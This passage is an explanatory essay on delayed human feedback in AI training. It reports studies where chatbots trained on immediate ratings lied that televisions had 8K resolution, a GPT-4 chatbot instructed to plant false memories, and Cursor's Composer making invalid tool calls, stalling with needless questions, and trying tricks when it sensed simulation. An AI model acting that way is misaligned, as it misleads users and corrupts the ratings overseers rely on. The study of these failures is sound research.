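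The tools became more useful, or at least more popular, and that alone changed which tasks were logged, without any interference by the AI. A developer who trains an assistant on time saved would face the same problem, and it would grow as the assistant improved. METR can't rely on self-reports instead. Some developers report very large speed-ups, and they may be right, but the first trial is a reason not to accept such reports without checking them. METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, as well as fixed tasks that the developer does not choose.

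### Why memory gives too much credit

Theories of change fit all of these cases to some extent. Students expect a course to teach them something, a man who had a counselor for five years expects the counseling to have helped, and developers expected AI to save them time. The developers' estimate afterward was so close to their forecast that they may have just repeated it.

People also tend to value what they have worked for, which psychologists call justification of effort. Aronson and Mills (1959) had some women go through an embarrassing initiation before joining a discussion group. These women rated a dull discussion more highly than women who had a mild initiation or none. The same effect could have influenced what students reported about the study-skills course, because those who took it had put in effort and those on the waiting list had not. Conway and Ross's comparison can't separate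 this effect from that of a theory of change, since the students who had put in effort were also the ones who had the theory.

Effort justification fits the coding trial poorly, because some developers told the researchers that working with AI took less effort. Becker and colleagues list this among the factors whose role in the slowdown is unclear, but the lower effort might help explain the misjudgment. An hour spent reading an assistant's suggestions may feel shorter than an hour spent writing code, and people who judge time by how tired they are would then think the assistant had saved them time. If so, an assistant could raise its later ratings by making work feel easy, whether or not the work got done sooner. Ease is a real benefit for some users, and the assistant's developer would need to ask about it separately.

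Knowing the outcome distorts memory in another way. Bernstein (2016) recounts how Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked people to rate the chances of various events on President Nixon's coming trip to China and the Soviet Union, including a meeting with Chairman Mao. After the trip, participants remembered their predictions as closer to what had happened than they really were. Some who had thought the meeting unlikely remembered expecting it. Similarly, a student whose laptop has died by mid-afternoon may remember always doubting the assistant's claim that the battery would last ten hours. She might then rate the assistant less harshly because she believes it never fooled her. The battery log can correct her view of the battery, but she needs the saved conversation to check what the assistant claimed and how she responded.

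Unlike these errors, suggestion comes from someone else, whose question or comment adds a detail that the person later takes for her own memory. An assistant that stays in touch with a user has many chances to add such details.

### A chatbot that changed what witnesses remembered

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) directly tested how a chatbot's suggestions affect memory. The team included Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist whose earlier experiments showed how leading questions alter what witnesses remember. The researchers had 200 people watch a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a store. After the participants played Pac-Man for a few minutes, the researchers randomly split them into four groups of 50.

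The control group had no interview. A second group filled in a form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One asked whether there was a security camera where the robbers had dropped off the car, although the robbers had come on foot. A third group got the same questions from a chatbot that followed a fixed script. The last group talked to a GPT-4 chatbot that also commented on their answers. The researchers had instructed it to confirm the false details, often with elaboration, and to tell people who resisted that their answer did not match the evidence or what most people had said. Both chatbot groups believed they were talking to a police chatbot.

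Everyone then answered questions about the video, and almost everyone answered the same questions again a week later. Chan and colleagues counted a false memory whenever a participant leaned toward "yes" on one of the five false details.

| Group | False memories out of five, same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Misleading form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
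| Chatbot that commented on answers | 1.82 | 1.84 |

On the first day, people who had talked to the commenting chatbot accepted 36% of the false details, compared with 11% in the control group and 22% among those who filled in the form. They were also about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group, and were still more confident a week later. Confidence in true memories was about the same in every group. One participant told the chatbot they were not sure any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match its records and that only a few people had noticed the detail. The participant later reported having seen a tattoo, although none of the robbers had one.

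False memories in the chatbot group did not fade over a week in which no new evidence arrived. But the control group's errors nearly doubled, so the gap between the two groups narrowed from 1.28 to 0.82. If a system could earn reward by planting false details, waiting a week would have reduced its advantage over a system that left memory alone by about a third. People would have been no better informed, though, because the gap narrowed only as the control group's memory got worse. A week is also short compared with the months a developer might wait.

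The form's leading questions alone doubled the false memories on the first day. That result matters as much as the chatbot's, because developers write questions too. If a developer emails users the question "How much time did the assistant save you?", the wording implies that it saved some. Asking "Did the task take more time than usual, less, or about the same?" avoids that assumption.

The experiment differs from a user rating an assistant. Participants recalled a stranger's crime, had nothing at stake, and may have deferred to what they took for a police system. They judged facts about a video, whereas a rating of past help also includes gratitude and taste. A user who remembers her own laptop dying in a lecture has stronger evidence against a false suggestion than someone who saw a silent video once. On the other hand, the conversations lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, and some people talk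 to an assistant every day.

### When an error in memory becomes an opening for gaming

Faulty recollection does not by itself make a reward easier to game. Suppose that memory adds the same amount, m, to the score of any assistant. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

σ(β × ((R(A) + m) − (R(B) + m))) = σ(β × (R(A) − R(B)))

and m cancels out. Users would be too generous to everyone, and training would favor the same behavior as before. Random errors would slow the training down without pointing it anywhere in particular.

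Errors in users' memory become a problem for training when an assistant's behavior changes their size. Suppose two assistants give equally good help, but users remember the first as one point better than it was and the second as two points better. The second will win most comparisons, and training will reinforce whatever it did to get the extra point. It is therefore useful to ask in each case whether the helper could have made the error larger.

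The evidence doesn't settle what about the course, the counselors or the coding tools led people to overrate the help. Conway and Ross compared a course with no course, so they didn't test the effect of repeatedly telling students how far they had come. Their result makes it plausible that an assistant could inflate its ratings by regularly remarking on a user's progress, which would strengthen her belief that she has changed. The Massachusetts counselors may have won over the boys through real affection, which nobody should want to train out of a helper. Because the coding trial was randomized, we can learn from it how the tools affected working time, but much less about which of their features made developers misjudge that effect.

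Only the chatbot experiment varied the helper's behavior and measured the effect on memory. Participants came to remember the same false details more often when the chatbot commented on their answers than when it followed a script. This shows that a system can alter what people remember, at least of a video, but not that it would learn to do so, because Chan and colleagues wrote the manipulation into the chatbot's instructions. To learn it in training without such instructions, the system would have to make comments like these occasionally, the comments would have to raise users' later scores, and the developer would have to trace the rise back to them, which is harder after a delay of weeks.

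A fairly cheap experiment could help show whether praise changes how users remember their progress and rate the help they received. A developer could ask users to rate their own skill, then randomly assign them to an assistant that praises their progress or one that doesn't. A month later, both groups would recall their first rating and score the help. If the praised users remembered a lower start and gave higher scores, but both groups did equally well on a skills test, then rewarding those scores would teach the assistant to praise.

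## Shopping and everyday advice rated before and after the outcome is known

A shopper who asks for a television with 8K resolution can check the screen soon after buying it and find out whether the assistant told her the truth, without relying on her memory of the conversation. Liang and colleagues used shopping for their main experiments with delayed feedback. They trained some chatbots on the reactions of simulated customers who had only heard the advice, and others on the reactions of simulated customers who had also learned how the purchase turned out. They then tested the chatbots with real people. The evidence on everyday advice outside the laboratory is much more limited, since the field study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues had eight participants.

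### Keeping the assistant's message out of the forecast

Liang and colleagues contrast the foresight value, which rests on beliefs that the assistant may have influenced, with the hindsight value, which adds up what the person actually gains:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Each r is the benefit at one step in time, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later benefits count for less. If γ is 0.9, a television that gives her one point of benefit a month is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or 2.71 points, over three months.

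Ideally, people would live through the outcome before rating the advice. But exposing them to the real consequences of bad advice is expensive and ethically difficult, so Liang and colleagues simulate the outcome. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a customer talks to the assistant and decides what to do. A language model acting as a simulator then generates what happens next, and the customer rates the service after seeing it. The value that this rating is meant to track is the expected hindsight value,

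V(z) = Σ P(s | w) × EU(s, z)

where P(s | w) is how likely the simulator considers each state of the world, s, given its own information, w. It replaces the customer's belief in the formula for foresight value. Her state of mind after the conversation, z, stays in the second term because it still determines what she does.

The developer leaves the conversation out of the simulator's prompt to keep w independent of the advice. If the prompt included a false claim such as "this model has 8K resolution", the simulator might describe a happy customer watching 8K films, which would make the claim appear true.

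Suppose the product listing omits the resolution, and the simulator puts the chance that the television is 8K at 30%. If a suitable television is worth +1 and an unsuitable one −1, an assistant that talks the customer into buying it earns −0.4 on average, whatever it claims. If the assistant instead admits that the resolution isn't listed and she leaves without buying, it earns 0. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulator matter less than errors in the customer's belief, because the assistant can't influence the simulator with what it says and so has no incentive to try.

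An assistant can still gain reward from those errors by steering customers toward products that the simulator overrates. If the simulator puts the chance of 8K at 70% when it is really 30%, the purchase appears to be worth +0.4. Training would then reward the assistant for persuading the customer to buy something worth −0.4 to her on average. She also rates the service with the conversation still in view, so a pleasant manner could raise the rating even when the simulator is accurate.

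### A simulated shop and its scoring rule

In the examples from the simulated marketplace, a customer considers three versions of a product, such as a television or a refrigerator, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot can read a listing that leaves some features unspecified, but the customer can't see it and has to ask. She has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some scenarios she also wants the lowest price. Liang and colleagues then score what she did with a fixed rule they call true utility.

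| What the customer does | True utility |
|---|---|
| Buys nothing | 0 |
| Buys an item without the required feature | −1 |
| Buys an item with the feature, when price is not a priority | 1 |
| Buys an item with the feature, when price is a priority | Price of the cheapest suitable item ÷ price she paid |

Suppose price is a priority and the cheapest suitable item costs $400. If the customer pays $500 for another suitable item, her utility is 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8. An unsuitable item gives her −1, and buying nothing gives her 0. The rule is crude, because an unsuitable item scores −1 whether she paid $50 or $1,800, and any suitable purchase, however overpriced, ranks above no purchase. But the rule doesn't depend on her opinion, so Liang and colleagues can compare her satisfaction with it.

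In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three available, priced at $1,021, $1,486 and $1,816, had it. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told her that the two cheaper ones did. She bought the $1,021 set, pleased to save $465 over the $1,486 one, and her utility was −1. A chatbot trained with simulated outcomes told her that none of the three met her requirement, and she bought nothing, for a utility of 0.

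### Training on simulated outcomes

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small models from 2023 and 2024. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It visited two stores, chose what to buy in each, and picked the store whose service it preferred. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these comparisons to train each chatbot. In one condition, the customer compared the stores before learning how its purchases turned out. In another, called partial hindsight, it first learned part of the outcome, such as whether the item it had bought met the requirement.

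The researchers showed ten of the training scenarios to people, 30 per scenario, to check whether the simulated customer behaved like a person. The model's preferred store matched the majority's choice in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten are encouraging but compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 70%. Comparing the model's choice with the majority's also doesn't show how much the 30 people disagreed.

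The table shows results for Llama-2-7B trained with two methods. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the chatbot keeps producing new replies during training, and a reward model scores them. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the chatbot to fit a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model. Liang and colleagues rescaled the satisfaction ratings to the same −1 to 1 range as utility.

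| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight, weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The chatbot trained with PPO on immediate feedback received nearly perfect ratings while leaving its customers worse off than if they had never visited the store. Their average utility was −0.71, and only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of customers made one. During training, their satisfaction rose as their utility fell. The chatbot was gaming its ratings, though no one had instructed it to mislead customers.

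The instructions for the satisfaction rating reserved a five for "clear, accurate, and highly helpful information" and a one for misleading or incorrect information. The simulated customer still gave mostly fives, because it had no way to tell that the information was false.

With immediate feedback, PPO left customers significantly worse off than DPO did. A likely reason is that a chatbot that keeps receiving scores for new replies has more chances to discover what fools the rater. With partial hindsight, the two methods reached the same utility.

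For the row with the weaker simulator, Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes with the small chatbot model instead of the 70-billion-parameter one. Utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger one, a difference that could be noise, so the simulator's errors seem to have done little harm in this setting. But the simulator mainly had to work out whether an item had a particular feature, which is much easier than predicting whether a user will be glad in a year that she changed careers.

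Even with partial hindsight, average utility was only 0.18 out of a maximum of 1, though some scenarios offer no suitable product, so the highest possible utility in those is 0. Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle hindsight", in which the customer has full information about the outcome. They report that satisfaction and utility then moved together.

The effects of training partly carried over to other tasks. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model gives true answers to questions that invite false ones, chatbots trained on immediate feedback did worse than the original models, and those trained with hindsight did better. On HaluEval, where a model has to detect made-up content, the original Llama-3-8B got 57% of the question-answering items right, compared with 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after hindsight training.

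The version that Liang and colleagues published in July 2026, in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, adds restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, and hindsight again gives better results. The simulation makes these settings as checkable as shopping, although they sound more subjective. Each restaurant profile, for example, lists features such as ambiance, service quality and dessert quality as present, absent or unspecified. A simulated diner can therefore discover that a restaurant lacks good ambiance in the same way a shopper discovers that a television lacks 8K resolution. Diners in a real restaurant may disagree about its ambiance, and no listing can settle the disagreement.

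### Two hundred shoppers learn what they bought

Liang and colleagues next recruited 200 people online and assigned each to one of ten shopping scenarios and one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. They had trained one version on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight, both with DPO. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about that feature or the price. The researchers had generated the chatbot's possible replies in advance. Participants then bought something or left, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

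| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, with a difference of 0.05 that is less than half its standard error, although the first chatbot had a hallucination rate of 80% across the ten scenarios and the second had a rate of zero. A developer relying on these ratings would have had no reason to pick the honest chatbot. The chatbots' second ratings differed by more than a point.

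The immediate rating also didn't help identify which customers the first chatbot had served well, because its correlation with true utility was not statistically significant. For the chatbot trained with hindsight, higher immediate ratings did go with higher utility. An immediate rating can thus stop being informative when an assistant stops telling the truth, which is when a developer most needs it.

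Liang and colleagues calculated that, if the two chatbots were equal, a difference in later ratings this large would arise by chance about 4 times in 100 million. That probably overstates the certainty. The replies were generated in advance, so people who asked the same chatbot the same question in the same scenario presumably read the same words. The comparison therefore depends more on the ten scenarios than on 200 independent conversations. Still, the chatbot trained with hindsight had higher utility and higher later ratings in most of the scenarios, so one or two unusual cases did not produce the result.

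The study provides much less evidence about the effect of waiting. The median participant finished in 4 minutes and 54 seconds, so the "later" rating came minutes after the first. Between the two ratings, buyers learned whether the purchase met the requirement, but they had no time to forget the conversation, hear from the chatbot again or become attached to the television. Because the second rating was informed by the outcome but barely delayed, its success is evidence for showing people the outcome. A third group that gave a second rating without learning anything new would have shown how much of the change came from being asked twice.

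In an earlier abstract, Liang and colleagues credited "the hindsight gained by simply delaying human feedback", but in later versions they credit what the rater observes.

The participants also spent no money, and the researchers had given them a requirement instead of asking what they wanted. A real buyer may discover things that a message confirming one feature would leave out. She may be happy with the set even though she can't see the difference between 4K and 8K, or she may find that the sound is terrible.

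Finally, the chatbots learned from a simulated customer's preferences. The experiment shows that people were better off with the chatbot trained this way, but it didn't test training on real people's later ratings. Real people reply irregularly, misremember and sometimes blame an assistant for a delivery driver's mistake.

### Shoppers who never find out

Participants who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. Liang and colleagues do not report those ratings separately, but the published averages and standard deviations allow a rough estimate of how many there were. If every suitable purchase scored exactly 1, the average squared utility equals the share of people who bought something. For the chatbot trained with hindsight, that is 0.60² + 0.43², or 54%, which leaves 46% who bought nothing. The same calculation for the other chatbot leaves 22% who bought nothing.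 Both the 46% and the 22% would be smaller if price lowered some of the scores.

So up to about half of the later ratings for the better chatbot may have come from people who had learned nothing new. Many of them had probably received good advice, since buying nothing is the right choice when no product is suitable. But the procedure couldn't reveal when a chatbot had wrongly talked someone out of a suitable product. In one conversation from the comparison of human and simulated customers, the chatbot told a shopper that two vacuum cleaners were not cordless, "as their power type is not specified", and she bought nothing. If one of them was cordless, she missed a purchase worth up to one point without finding out.

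Training by comparison offers some protection, because a customer who found a suitable product at the other store would probably prefer that store. In ordinary use, nobody visits a second store just to compare, so an assistant that learned from real buyers' later ratings could avoid bad ratings by discouraging purchases whenever it was unsure.

Buyers can also miss something important. Liang and colleagues include an example in which a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but can't see the prices. The listing gives three options:

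- A costs $950 and has adjustable racks.
- B costs $770 and has adjustable racks.
- C costs $584, with the racks unspecified.

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that C had adjustable racks, and the customer bought it. The one trained with partial hindsight said that only A met the requirement. Buying A gave the customer a utility of 770 ÷ 950, or 0.81, when she could have had 1. On delivery she would find that A's racks were adjustable and have no reason to complain, because using A would teach her nothing about B.

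Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to conceal or misstate prices. The customer can check the dishwasher's feature, but whether it was the best buy is a credence quality, meaning she can't judge it from the machine she received. This problem is easy to fix here because the store has all three prices. A program could compute the ratio without asking the customer, provided the chatbot can't edit the listing.

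### What the theorem assumes

Liang and colleagues support their method with a theorem about how closely a rater's choices approach the ideal as she sees more of the outcome. Suppose she compares conversations A and B after seeing N further steps of what each led to. The probability that she prefers A then lies between

σ(β × (R(A) − R(B) − e)) and σ(β × (R(A) − R(B) + e))

where R is the total value of each course of events, σ and β have the same meanings as in the earlier preference formula, and

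e = γ^(N+1) × (highest possible reward − lowest possible reward) ÷ (1 − γ)

The unseen future could change the comparison by at most e. Because γ is below 1, e shrinks toward zero as N grows.

Suppose each step is a week, rewards run from −1 to 1, γ is 0.9 and β is 1. If A is one point better than B, an ideal rater prefers A 73% of the time. With no hindsight, e is 18, and the theorem allows almost any probability. With 20 weeks of hindsight, e is 2.2, and the probability is between 23% and 96%. With 50 weeks, e is 0.09, and the probability is between 71% and 75%.

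The mathematics is simple, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions. Rewards must stay within fixed limits, and the person must discount the future at a constant rate. The rater must choose according to the total value of what she observes, with random errors but no systematic ones, and the two courses of events must begin from the same information. N counts only the steps that the rater has seen, so if she waits 50 weeks without finding anything out, N is still 0.

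The theorem also leaves out deception. A rater without hindsight makes mistakes in the theorem because part of the outcome lies in the future, and e would be just as large if the assistant had been completely honest. Protection against the assistant's influence comes instead from keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. A real person who waits 50 weeks lacks this protection, because she heard everything the assistant told her.

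Liang and colleagues' model represents what a person wants as a single fixed quantity, θ. In the marketplace, the researchers wrote down the customer's requirement before the conversation began, so if the chatbot persuaded her that nobody needs 8K, her 4K television would still score −1. A real customer who had changed her mind would rate it highly, and an observer couldn't easily tell whether the chatbot had taught her something about televisions or talked her out of what she wanted. Writing down the user's goal before the advice starts is an easy precaution for a developer, but it also means penalizing an assistant that gives someone a good reason to want something else.

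In Liang and colleagues' setup, the assistant also does nothing after giving its advice. They divide time into an interaction phase and an acting phase, and only the person acts and observes in the second. Their pseudocode draws the later actions from the assistant's policy, but their definitions of hindsight value do not, and the paper doesn't explain why the pseudocode does. A commercial assistant stays available while the person acts on its advice and sees the results. The theorem has no term for what the assistant might do then, such as explaining away a bad result or helping to fix the problem.

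Liang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the same outcome may be worth more to one person than to another, and they suggest adding models of particular users to the simulation. This would help when people want different things from a television. For a purely subjective consequence, however, it would replace the person's own report with a prediction of it.

### Everyday advice, rated again two days later

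Gebreegziabher and colleagues studied people using commercial chatbots for their own tasks, which makes their study more realistic than the marketplace but much harder to interpret. For two weeks, eight people used the researchers' browser extension, BITE, which recorded conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine topics, including shopping, travel and homework. It captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, 44 hours later on average.

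Shopping made up 9.6% of the captured conversations and travel 5.8%, while homework made up 69%. If the same proportions held among the 71 conversations with two ratings, about seven concerned shopping and four travel. Six of the eight participants were students or teaching assistants.

BITE required an email on the same topic to have a similarity score above 0.5 with the conversation to trigger the second rating. The score was the number of distinct words the two texts shared, divided by the number of distinct words in both combined. If a conversation contains 300 distinct words and a booking confirmation contains 100, the score can't exceed 0.33, even if every word of the email also appears in the conversation. The rule therefore favors emails with about as much text as the conversation, which may not be the ones that report an outcome. The model that sorted material by topic was right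 77% of the time in a separate test on 200 conversations.

At the second rating, BITE showed participants the original question and answer again, along with a summary of related activity. They therefore didn't have to remember what the chatbot had told them, but many may still not have known how things had turned out. Probably some of the 71 second ratings were based on knowing the outcome, and others were second thoughts about the same text. The published results do not separate the two.

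Participants used a scale from 1 to 5. The average changes below appear to cover all 71 conversations, including those with no change.

| Quality rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

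The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed if nothing had really changed, and researchers commonly treat a value below .05 as significant. Only the change in trust met that standard, and it did so narrowly. If nothing had changed on any of the five scales and the tests were independent, there would be a 23% chance of at least one value below .05. Gebreegziabher and colleagues mention no correction for this, though they call their findings exploratory. Participants also rated how helpful each response was, which is the question closest to what a developer would train on, but the results table does not include those ratings.

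The clarity tests seem to rest on only a few people. All 29 changes in the clarity ratings were decreases. If they had come from 29 independent raters, chance would produce that pattern about 4 times in a billion, yet the reported p-value is .068. The standard approximation for this test gives .068 when four people all move in the same direction. It gives .083, the p-value reported for harmfulness, when three people all move by the same amount. The researchers therefore probably compared participants instead of conversations, which was the right choice because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. But then perhaps only four people changed their view of clarity, and four people would all move the same way by chance one time in eight.

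A sample of eight is enough to show that the method works in practice and that some people revise their ratings after two days, but it is too small to establish whether users in general come to trust chatbot advice less, or by how much. One participant who had a bad week could account for much of the drop in trust, and the averages don't show whether that happened.

The limits of the rating scale could also explain the direction of the changes. Someone who gives an answer five out of five for clarity can only lower the score later, and someone who gives it the minimum for harm can only raise it. If most first ratings were close to the favorable end of the scale, careless or random second ratings would make the chatbots look worse. A comparison group that re-rated conversations at a random time, without a related email, would have helped to separate this effect from real reassessment.

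Taking part in the study may also have changed people's standards. One participant said the repeated questions had made her notice how often the chatbot agreed with her, and she decided not to take all of its feedback so seriously. This may have made her a better judge, but it would also lower her second ratings whether or not the advice had failed. A developer couldn't count on the same effect in users who weren't in a study.

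In interviews, participants gave three kinds of reasons for changing their minds. One was that they had tried the advice. The same woman followed a recipe, but she needed YouTube to understand the confusing parts and made less food than she had expected. She had not rated this conversation through BITE. A man planning a trip used a chatbot's suggestions for hotels and attractions, but he changed the schedule and found the advice less dependable for hotel prices.

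Other participants said it took work to reconstruct what they had asked for and what they had done since. Records of the pages they had visited between the two ratings helped. BITE kept this history on the participant's computer and asked permission to share only the part between the conversation and the email. Most were comfortable with that, though three wanted finer control, such as approving individual pages. Further evidence didn't always lower the chatbot's scores. After discussing a school project with it, a teaching assistant read several research papers and then raised his scores for relevance and accuracy.

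The remaining reason was a check against an outside source. In the clearest example, a realtor asked ChatGPT about a workplace policy and emailed the answer to her colleagues, completely sure of it. One of them replied that the policy had been repealed. The realtor confirmed this elsewhere and lowered her rating. If the colleague had not known about the repeal, the realtor might have been just as sure two days later.

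## Software: whether the code still runs and stays in use

The realtor learned that the policy had changed only because a colleague knew about it. Someone who asks an assistant for a program can often check for herself whether it works by running it. Code is among the easiest AI outputs to check, and companies already train coding models on automatic tests and on what users do with the results. If waiting for evidence makes a reward harder to game, it should do so for code. But the quick checks on a program miss a lot, and the slow ones are harder to interpret than they seem.

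### What each check misses

Suppose the owner of a small shop asks an AI assistant for a program that adds 8% sales tax to her invoices. The program starts, and a test invoice for $100 comes to $108. A friend who writes software reads the code and approves it. The owner uses the program every day for a year before her accountant notices that it has been charging tax on gift cards, which are exempt. The earlier checks were accurate, but none of them covered gift cards.

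| Check | Typical wait | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The program compiles, meaning a computer can translate it into a form that runs | Seconds | Whether its results are right |
| It passes its tests | Minutes | Any case the tests leave out |
| A reviewer accepts it | Hours or days | Faults that don't show on reading |
| It stays in the codebase, the project's collected code | Weeks to years | Faults nobody has noticed, and code nobody runs |
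| Nobody traces a fault to it | Months to years | Faults that people blame on something else |

The last two checks become more informative with time only if someone uses the program.

### Training Composer on live use

Cursor, the company whose editor the developers in the coding trial mostly used, also makes a coding model called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains the model on the reactions of people using it for their own work. Cursor releases a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, and records how users respond. It turns billions of tokens (word fragments) from these interactions into reward signals and adjusts the model to score higher. It then runs the new version through its own coding tests to catch serious regressions before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can replace the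 model several times a day.

Cursor updates its model quickly so that its training data comes from the same version it is training. Older data makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. At one checkpoint every five hours, a report on whether code still worked after eight weeks would arrive about 270 versions late.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions on live users. The agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These are Cursor's own figures, and the company didn't publish sample sizes, margins of error or how long an edit had to stay in place to count. It also didn't specify whether the changes are relative. If 80% of edits persisted before, a relative gain of 2.28% would bring that to 81.8%.

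Composer usually receives this live feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so it is hardly delayed. In that time a user may run the code and see it crash, so her reaction can reflect a real outcome, but she will rarely come across anything like the gift-card fault. She also decides whether to keep the edit based on whether she believes the code works. Persistence over an hour is therefore closer to an immediate rating than to a record of outcomes. Persistence over a year is better evidence that the code works, because she has had more chances to hit a fault, but code can persist for years and still be wrong.

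Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours. Users would then give feedback less often, but on a complete piece of work instead of a single edit. They would still give it on delivery, before they had relied on the work.

### Failures that never receive a score

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing.

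Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. The expected reward for trying is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

A discarded case gets a reward of 0, so breaking the call gives an expected reward 0.6 higher than trying, although the user gets nothing. With these rewards, breaking the call gives a higher expected reward than trying on every task where the chance of success is below one half.

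Discarding failures also makes the results look better. A model might have a 90% chance of success on each of 50 easy tasks and a 20% chance on each of 50 hard ones. If it tries them all, it completes 55, for an average reward of 0.10. If it makes broken calls on the hard ones, it completes 45, but Cursor would score only the 50 easy tasks, for an average reward of 0.80. The recorded success rate rises from 55% to 90%, while users get ten fewer working programs.

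Some training methods compare each score with an average, which makes a discarded case equivalent to an average score. If the average is 0.5, a model benefits from breaking the call whenever its chance of success is below 75%. A better model would then benefit from abandoning tasks that a weaker one would have tried.

Cursor now includes broken calls as negative examples. If each one lowers the score by one point, trying the hard task at −0.6 is the better choice again.

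Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it lost nothing for code it hadn't written. This was harder to correct because some questions are useful. If the user's answer would raise the chance of success from 20% to 80%, the expected reward for the edit rises from −0.6 to +0.6, and the model should ask. If the answer would change nothing, asking only wastes the user's time. If the reward is calculated as soon as the model asks, it is 0 in both cases. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and says the rate of editing would otherwise have fallen sharply. It changed the reward function to stop the decline but hasn't published the new rule.

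Composer avoided these penalties by not writing code, without having to mislead anyone about it. Waiting longer for feedback wouldn't have helped, because unwritten code produces no later evidence.

Delayed feedback leaves more outcomes missing, and missing outcomes can hide a program's faults. If a shop owner finds a program so awkward that she gives up after a week, her accountant never discovers its tax error. A developer who ignores missing outcomes would then rate an unusable program above a usable one with a fault. Counting every missing outcome as a failure removes that advantage, but it also penalizes good programs whose users leave for unrelated reasons.

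That may be acceptable. Suppose 40% of users disappear whatever the assistant does. An assistant that succeeds 80% of the time would average −0.04, and one that succeeds 60% of the time would average −0.28. The better assistant still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.24, so the developer needs more data to detect it.

A similar choice is whether to train on attempts that run past the maximum length. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites research in which leaving them out made the model's outputs grow too quickly, as one would expect if exceeding the limit were no longer penalized. Other studies had mixed results. Cursor saw no benefit from leaving them out in small trials and kept them in.

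### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any step between the user's reaction and the final reward may contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users who need working code are "less forgiving". Cursor can then use each attempt to cheat as a bug report to repair the reward.

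Cursor's experience with simulated training gives this some support. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment, and then tries tricks to raise its reward. During simulated training, Cursor also saw the model start to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or use only the terminal. The company added rewards to discourage habits like these, which might have annoyed a real user immediately.

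The argument is weaker for faults that users don't notice. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model, but whether it does is in dispute. A user can see a broken tool call or a pointless question during the session, but she can't complain about the gift-card fault until she knows of it. Cursor also didn't need user complaints to catch the clarifying questions, because it was already monitoring how often Composer made edits.

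A model can also flatter real users, as ChatGPT did in April 2025, which isn't a problem with automatic tests. Cursor's claim is most convincing for programs that fail in front of the user, where an hour may be long enough.

### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Flattery can't change the result of an automatic test, but the test may be badly designed. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before it was fixed, and it succeeds if its change passes tests it can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers select 500 of the better-designed problems, which it released as SWE-bench Verified.

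OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are seriously flawed.

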